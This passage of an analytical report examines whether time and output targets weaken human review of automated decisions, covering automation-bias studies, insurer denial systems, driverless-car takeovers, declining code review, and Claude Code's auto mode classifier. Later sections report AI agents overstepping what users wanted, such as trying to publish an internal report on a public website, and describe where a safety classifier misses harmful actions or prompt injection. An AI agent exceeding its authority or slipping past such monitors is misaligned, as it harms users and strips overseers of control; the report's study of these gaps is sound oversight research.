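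The conclusion therefore depends on the measure. Time pressure had no apparent effect on how often experts abandoned a correct answer, but it did move their answers further from the truth. With 28 participants and errors in 7% of assessments, the count of abandoned answers also rests on few events, so a modest increase would have been hard to detect.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. This qualifies the bleak evidence from radiologists and airport screeners. Expertise may help people resist a wrong suggestion even if it doesn't stop them from missing rare targets. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier studies of time pressure, one in which it made people depend more on automation and another in which they depended on it less.

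### Losing the skill to step in

Experience helps only while people keep practising. In 1983 Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies to AI agents. When a machine takes over the routine work, operators practise less and know less about what is happening. Their employer still expects them to step in when the machine fails, which may be when the work is hardest. They become less prepared to do this as the machine improves.

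There is some evidence of this loss of skill among doctors. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on AI-assisted endoscopy, in which repeated reliance on AI recommendations appeared to weaken doctors' performance when they worked without the AI. In a before-and-after comparison like this, a change in patients or workload could also lower the number of problems doctors find. To attribute a decline to lost skill, researchers would have to rule out such changes or compare the doctors with similar colleagues who never used the AI.

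People don't lose their skill at a task within an hour. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, and participants showed no lasting decline when they took a task back. The researchers cautioned that longer periods of automation might have a different effect. A reviewer may go months without deciding a case herself.

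The reviewer's task during those months probably matters too. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press) reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. An agent that presents a finished refund decision with an "approve" button also gives a direct answer, which saves time but may carry the same risk.

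Reviewing is also weaker practice than doing the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the tests. These shortcuts save effort, but developers who use them get little practice at finding the faults that tests miss. Newcomers may never develop that skill at all. A refund reviewer who has only approved or rejected an agent's proposals might not know what evidence an experienced clerk would look for.

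A high escalation rate wouldn't by itself prevent this. Reviewers who get 2,000 cases a month with the agent's answer attached are practicing how to react to answers. To practice making decisions, they need cases without the answer, much as pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot.

### What a metric could add

Complacency and automation bias are easy to produce without efficiency metrics, which is the strongest evidence against blaming those metrics. Skitka's students missed two in five of their aid's omissions with no target for saving time. In the face-matching experiment, seeing a wrong answer reduced accuracy by 31% with the longest viewing time and 44% with the shortest. If those figures are roughly right, most of the loss in accuracy would have occurred without the extra time pressure. A company that only dropped its time target would probably still have reviewers who missed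 many errors.

Of the ways a metric can make monitoring worse, reducing the time people spend on each case has the strongest evidence, because the luggage experiment found a clear increase in misses. There is weaker evidence that time pressure makes people accept more of an AI's wrong answers. The face-matching and pathology experiments both found that people relied more on the AI under time pressure, but neither found a significant rise in the number of errors they accepted.

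Employers can also use the time they save to give each reviewer more cases. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a larger caseload. In the closest evidence, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. This suggests that competing tasks make monitoring worse, but it doesn't show whether more of the same work, such as twice as many refunds to review, does too.

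A metric could also give reviewers who want good figures a motive to agree with the agent, because approving a proposal usually takes less time than building a case against it. The chatbot experiments suggest that rewards and feedback can make people more willing to disagree, and rewards for speed seem likely to have the opposite effect. But the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied hardly responded to imposed accountability, so the size of such an effect is uncertain. Laboratory sessions are also short, while a workplace target can affect someone's pay and reputation for years.

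Finally, a target for human-minutes per decision can discourage the remedies for complacency, even if it doesn't change how closely reviewers pay attention. Bursts of known errors and practice without the agent's answer take up human time without completing any more refunds. If the refund company's reviewers spent four hours a month deciding old cases from scratch, human-minutes per decision would rise from 0.6 to 0.624. A manager trying to reach a target of 0.5 would see that as a setback.

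## What happened where reviewers worked under time or output targets?

The effects of a target are harder to isolate in a workplace than in a laboratory because workplaces seldom have a comparison group. The cases here come from health insurance, immigration enforcement, driverless car testing and software. Only the software case involved AI agents of the kind discussed so far. In the others, people checked simpler systems or colleagues' proposals, under pressure to be quick, to agree or to step in less often.

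### Denying claims in batches

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on denials of the mismatched claims in batches, without seeing any patient records.

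300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna allotted four minutes to another kind of review, and at that pace the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 60 full-time doctors.

An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. The saving was about $135 per denial, probably less than the cost of a proper review, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors barely looked at the claims. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrongful denials would never have come to its attention.

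Every month Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The scorecard is weak evidence that a target eroded review, because the system had already removed the patient's file from the process, and a doctor with no quota would have faced the same batch of denials. The case is much better evidence of what can happen when a company designs a process around the cost of review. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the team behind the system, said that having doctors review each denial would add administrative expense and wasn't efficient.

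Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong. One patient appealed a $350 bill for a vitamin D test, and seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that the test had been necessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could use it to reject claims without examining them.

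Patients sued Cigna, and the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of their case proceed. Cigna's policies allegedly promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The court held that an algorithm can't make that decision just because "a medical director pushes the button". It also dismissed all claims for unpaid benefits and accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the patients' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx.

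At that stage, the court largely had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so its ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna (2025) later denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August, the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### Four minutes per case

Cigna's doctors also decided individual requests for costly drugs and surgery, and the company did measure how long these took. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) draws on company dashboards, emails and a recorded phone call. The dashboards for early 2022 listed a "handle time" for each type of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna described this as the average time its doctors took, but Debby Day, who worked there for more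 than 16 years, and others said it was the most they were supposed to spend.

Each doctor also had a score. The reporters worked out a formula that matched the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the rest:

score = (cases handled × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

In October 2020 Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. If the four-minute allowance already applied, the 70% target left her about 5.7 minutes of working time for each advance request.

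The formula does not factor in whether a decision was right. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell them. She also said she caught errors in files nurses had prepared. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound on the grounds that the patient didn't need a neck scan, but the injury was to the hip. Finding such a mistake lowered Day's score if it took longer than the time allowed.

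Day and another former Cigna doctor said colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial and moving on, which staff called "click and close". Cigna said it didn't know the term and wouldn't tolerate the practice. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since denials take more work. The former doctors said a denial was quicker because the nurse had already drafted it. If they are right, reviewers under time pressure tend to choose whichever answer is already drafted, which with an AI agent is normally the agent's own proposal.

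This is better evidence about time targets than the PxDx case because written records show managers enforcing the target against a particular reviewer. In a 2019 email, Day's manager also told her that case volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that it tied pay to handle times, says it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, and calls Day a "disgruntled former employee".

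The effect on decisions is less certain. Day says she refused to change how she worked, so her experience shows how a target can penalise a careful reviewer. The claim that other doctors became careless is based on former staff's recollections. Cigna could test it by comparing appeals before and after 2019, when Day says the metrics became more important.

### Staying within 1% of a prediction

Even without timing reviewers, an employer can press them to agree with a machine. naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, manages rehabilitation care for people on Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

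*Denied by AI*, an investigative series by the health news site STAT, reported that naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Employees who didn't follow the predictions closely risked losing their jobs. According to *Outrage of the Month*, an account of the reporting by the consumer group Public Citizen, the target applied even if Medicare's rules justified a longer stay.

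The algorithm predicted 16.6 days for one patient. Ross and Herman, the reporters behind the series, found that a naviHealth doctor had cited this figure in asserting that the patient no longer qualified for care, two days before the company denied payment. One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours. The target covered patient stays overall, so staff could perhaps have given one patient extra days by taking them from another, but it still left little room for overrides, however inaccurate the predictions were.

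KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* reports that before UnitedHealth bought the company, staff treated the prediction as a first guess and applied their own judgment. Afterwards, their new bosses told them they weren't really making the decisions. The comparison is useful because the same people did similar work under different rules, but it relies on employees' accounts, and other things may have changed with the new owner.

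UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the nH Predict algorithm was only a guide. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth business, said it isn't used to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that the companies used the algorithm to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements.

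That order, issued in March, gave the plaintiffs broad access to UnitedHealth's documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In August the parties were still arguing over whether the defendants could amend their case, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The main allegation remains unproven. The documents could eventually show how often staff departed from the prediction, and whether they did so less often after the target took effect.

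### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, found that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

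The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it has "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Even so, a target for the number of cases could favour acceptance. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute and rejecting it takes four, because a rejection requires an explanation. An official who rejects 10% of recommendations spends an average of 1.3 minutes per case, while one who rejects 2% spends 1.06. The second official looks more efficient because they spend 18% less time per case, but part of that difference may come from accepting recommendations that should have been rejected.

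Privacy International says officials face "punishing targets" and backlogs, and asks what would stop them from approving recommendations without proper scrutiny. This is a reasonable concern about the design, but the group's criticism doesn't include how often officials accept recommendations or how many accepted recommendations are wrong. The Home Office may have a good reason to ask officials to explain rejections, since the explanations could help it correct the tool. It could get the same benefit with less bias by asking for reasons for some acceptances too.

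Privacy International challenged IPIC and a second tool in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025. Computer Weekly reported that this could lead to a ban on the tools. The complaint is mainly about whether the Home Office processes migrants' data lawfully, so even a ruling against the ministry might not settle whether officials approve recommendations too readily.

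### Counting takeovers in driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars with a safety driver to report disengagements every year. A disengagement is when the driver takes control because the system has failed or because safety requires it. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement, so a company could rise in the rankings if its drivers took over less often.

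In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, up from about 200 a year earlier. Better software, easier roads, or a narrower view of which takeovers to report could each explain part of such an increase.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, is among the critics who warned that ranking companies by disengagements could discourage safety drivers from taking over. A driver who knows that each takeover counts against the company might wait a moment longer to see whether the car can handle the situation. That delay could be dangerous. Google reported that its drivers made 69 reportable takeovers for safety in the period up to November 2015. When it simulated what would have happened without them, the car hit something in 13 cases.

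The reports can't show whether any driver held back, because they list only the takeovers that happened. To find out, someone would need to look for near misses in which the driver should have taken over and didn't.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement reports with data on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. Most of these measures describe what the car does, so a cautious driver would be less likely to worsen the company's figures. A company could still set an internal target for takeovers.

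### One operator instead of two

The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in its driverless car tests in Arizona. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. On 18 March 2018, one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night.

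The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, published its findings in 2019. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention.

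The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber could have checked video of its operators but rarely did, and the NTSB found that removing the second operator made this weak supervision worse.

Uber had described the second operator's job as recording data, so the change officially removed clerical work. But a second person in the car would probably also have noticed the phone. An employer that classifies people's time by their official task can remove oversight without meaning to.

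The Uber crash is the only one of these cases in which an official investigation linked a staffing cut to weaker oversight. Still, it was a single crash, and a distracted operator might have missed Herzberg even with a colleague beside her. The operator was looking away and didn't decide against taking over, so there is also no sign that the intervention target mattered. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the operator could have prevented the crash. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it put two people in each car.

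### Twice as many code changes

The software case has much better data. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer, meaning the number of code changes each engineer gets into the product. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

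The company met its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose even more, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
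| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did more work in total but covered a smaller part of the code. If 39% of pull requests received written comments before and 21% of about three times as many did afterwards, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many pull requests received none.

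The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read every change as closely as before, especially since the median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. But an approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer barely looked, because a careful reading may have found nothing wrong.

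Careful human review didn't get faster at the company. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays eased because more changes bypassed this kind of review, and late in the period the company began letting AI review and approve some of them.

The target may have contributed little to this. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. He and colleagues also found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces or met the target mainly by working longer. The extra code would probably have strained reviewers even without a target, though the target may have encouraged developers to adopt AI and managers to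 accept thinner review. The researchers didn't estimate the target's separate effect on review.

Human reviewers are also commenting less at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had written on all changes in early 2024. On changes with no detected use of AI, the figure was 46%. About 80% of the changes without detected AI use still received a formal human review, as before, so counting reviews would not have revealed the decline in comments. These organisations may have had targets too, but the decline suggests that the company He and colleagues studied isn't unusual.

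### What reverts can and cannot reveal

He and colleagues looked for signs that less human review had let more faulty code through. One sign is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and a developer's share didn't rise after they started using AI. This is evidence against an immediate collapse in quality, because a sudden wave of obvious failures should have increased reverts.

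Reverts are less informative about faults that nobody notices, such as a security weakness that can sit in the code for years, and faults that developers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

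They tried to separate the two by checking what developers did in the week after a change. AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely than other changes to be followed by a bug fix from the same developer in the same repository, and 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature. Developers using AI were therefore busier in general, and the difference between the two figures wasn't statistically significant. The researchers call this result suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. The measure would also miss faults that a colleague repaired.

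A steady revert share also can't show how well reviewers are doing, because the share depends on how much faulty code reaches them. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 40 of them faulty, and reviewers catch half of the faulty ones, so 20 get through. If better AI tools cut the number of faulty changes to 25 and overloaded reviewers catch only a fifth of them, 20 still get through. The revert share could stay the same while the detection rate fell from 50% to 20%.

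He and colleagues found that human review declined, but the AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch. If so, the company saved human time without harming its product. The researchers couldn't rule out harm to quality, though, because their measures don't cover incidents, hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Pressure | Change in human review | Evidence that the pressure caused it |
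|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, batch denials | Cost of reviewing small claims | Denials averaging 1.2 seconds, according to company documents | Strong for the cost-saving design, weak for the scorecard |
| Cigna, individual requests | Minutes allotted per case | Former doctors describe hasty denials | Documents show the pressure; only testimony shows its effect |
| naviHealth | Stays within 1% of a prediction | Employees report losing discretion | Fairly strong, but the company disputes it in court |
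| Home Office | Extra work to reject | Not measured | None beyond the design |
| California road tests | Public counts of takeovers | Not measured | None beyond the incentive |
| Uber | One operator instead of two | Weaker supervision of a distracted operator | An official finding about one crash |
| Software company | Double the merged changes | Share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% | Moderate for the volume of AI-written code, weak for the target |

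The best-documented declines in review, at Cigna and the software company, came mainly from changes to the review process. Cigna's doctors approved denials without seeing a file, and the software company let more code bypass human review. The largest losses of oversight may be in cases that no reviewer examines, and a manager who worries only about reviewers rushing could miss them.

naviHealth comes closest to showing that a target can override people's judgment. The target concerned agreement with the algorithm, though, so it says little about what happens when an employer only limits reviewers' time. Day's account does concern time, but there is no published measure of how it affected decisions.

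These cases also aren't a representative sample. Journalists, campaigners and accident investigators look for failures, and a company that cut review time without harm would rarely attract their attention. The cases show that pressure on reviewers can coincide with poor oversight, but not how often it does.

A more convincing test would randomly assign a time target to some reviewers and none to the rest. Both groups would review a similar mix of cases from the same version of the agent. People who didn't know which reviewers had a target would then check a sample of all the decisions, including those reviewers approved and those the agent never escalated. A company can run an experiment like this during normal work, as Alibaba did when it tested its customer-service agent on Taobao.

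The refund company could do it too, if it split its escalated cases evenly between the two groups. Each group would then see about 60 wrong decisions a month. Under the usual statistical standards, and assuming wrong decisions are independent of each other, the company would need about 42 per group to notice a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 40%, which would take about three weeks. To notice a fall from 70% to 60%, close to the point at which shorter reviews stop saving money, it would need about 356 per group, or six months of cases.

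## Can fewer approvals make an agent safer?

Cigna and Uber cut human checking and put little in its place. The strongest argument for reducing human review is that a company could instead replace weak review with a better automatic check. If people approve nearly everything an agent asks for, removing most of their approval prompts reduces safety only slightly. The automatic check may stop more harm than they did, and they have more attention for questions that need a person.

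The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It compares users' approvals with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether the coding agent may carry out an action.

### How users answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for its work. Anthropic concludes that many users approve permission prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

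The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. But it suggests that people engage more when an agent asks what they want than when it asks whether a command is safe.

Users' settings are better evidence that many don't want to review commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gave them, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. So for many users, the realistic alternative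 to auto mode is almost no review.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

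| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected just 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

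People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but part of the drop could come from differences between the testers. Someone who approves everything quickly gets through more prompts, so unless the vendor placed the planted command at random, more of the testers who saw it late may have been careless from the start.

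Fatigue also explains less of the result than the fall suggests, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. On these figures, a company that only cut the number of prompts could expect its reviewers' detection rate to rise from 13.6% to about 17%. The case for auto mode therefore depends mainly on how good the automatic check is, and much less on reviewers being fresher.

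The testers had less reason to be careful than most users do, because they weren't working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. They also probably knew less about the project than its developer would. A developer with real data at risk would probably stop more than 13.6% of these commands, but would have to stop more than six times as many as the testers did to match auto mode. However, the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

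A more serious limit is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Many harmful actions look ordinary, and recognizing them takes knowledge the developer has, such as which of two similar databases customers are using. The experiment doesn't test such actions, and people might do relatively better on them.

It also measures only missed dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured false alarms separately in March, when auto mode blocked 0.4% of safe actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. If both sets of figures held, users reviewing every command would stop one or two of those 10. Auto mode would stop about nine but also block about 40 safe commands. A blocked agent usually tries another route without involving the user, so those false alarms would take up little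 human time.

### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severity ran from 0, for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

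Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the experiment with paid testers, this comparison covers real projects with real consequences.

But users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have switched it off for risky work, as some of Anthropic's customers do. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is.

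The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions is 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones is 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The true flagging rates might equally well favour auto mode, but Anthropic doesn't report them or the number of sessions it graded.

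Two other features of the comparison could make manual approval look worse than it is. Half of command-line users had rules that let some commands skip the prompt, so a session in manual mode could include a harmful command that nobody saw. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. The grading could also have counted an action as unintended because the user hadn't asked for it, even if the agent proposed it and the user knowingly agreed. The real-world figures are consistent with the experiment, but on their own they are weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

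### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineering account from March, explains which actions the classifier checks. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

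The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again and reasons through the case before deciding. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of safe actions to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. Human reviewers rarely have that protection, because an agent's proposal usually comes with a persuasive argument for it.

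In March, the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

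Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

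In a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, nearly all of the protection against prompt injection came from the Claude models themselves rather than from auto mode. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off.

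### What changed, and what still reaches a person

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, but later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still switch to manual mode. In that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

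Users who had switched off permission checks gain a check if they move to auto mode. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it aimed the feature mainly at users who had switched checks off. By August it was the default for both groups. The experiment with testers suggests that careful approvers are rare, which is a reasonable basis for a default, but that doesn't make auto mode better for the few who read every command.

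People keep several roles under auto mode:

- **After repeated blocks.** If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval.
- **When the agent is stuck.** After a block, it can ask the user for permission to go ahead. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.
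- **For actions that auto mode is designed never to approve.** These include sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- **For high-stakes changes.** Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

The rule about repeated blocks brings in a person when the agent is having trouble, which is probably a better use of attention than asking about every command. But it also hands a difficult situation to someone who may not have looked at the session for hours, which is an example of Bainbridge's irony of automation. Anthropic's study doesn't measure how well people handle the cases that auto mode returns to them.

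Some customers also decide for themselves which actions need human approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review before the agent comments on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three kept human approval where a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect someone else. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, however, so these examples don't show how most users behave.

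### Who benefits from fewer interruptions

Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, because Claude is a more valuable product when it finishes more work. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Among business customers who adopted Claude Code, those using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, by Anthropic's count. That incentive doesn't make the safety results wrong, but Anthropic designed the check, commissioned the experiment and chose which comparisons to publish.

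More work also means more chances for harm. In the experiment, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode. Auto mode would lose its advantage only if it led people to run nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. A 25% increase in output is far below that. But a company might let its agents do things it would not have allowed under manual approval, such as working unattended overnight with access to live systems. Then each missed command could do more harm, and the number of commands could also rise.

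Some of the evidence companies cite for auto mode is weaker than it looks. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the check works. But if the false alarm rate were 0.4%, a session of 26 safe actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto's figure could therefore come partly or entirely from false alarms. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out.

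In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious damage. That would limit the harm from any dangerous command that a person or a classifier missed.

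Researchers outside Anthropic have found that auto mode performs much worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, though the researchers say this isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The test predates the changes that Anthropic described in August. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran auto mode with another company's classifier model and found harm in 14.8% of risky tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval. Both studies show that auto mode misses a lot when requests are unclear or dangers are hidden, but neither gave people the same cases, so they don't show whether users would have done better.

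Wu and colleagues also point out that human and automatic approvers often can't tell from a command's text what it will do, because that depends on the files it uses. Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows an AI approver what changed, and undoes the changes if the approver objects. With Caper, 6.7% of the risky tasks ended in harm. In a separate test, an approver that couldn't see the effects blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 1.0% for one that could. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper with human reviewers, but a prompt that listed the files a command would delete would probably help human reviewers too. It would also let a company shorten reviews without rushing the people doing them.

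### When more escalation lets more danger through

If reviewers tire, asking them about more actions could make an agent less safe even without a better automatic check. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, works through this possibility with a simple model published in June 2026. A reviewer's reliability, or the chance that they stop a dangerous action put in front of them, is

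*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*min, 1 − *s* × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

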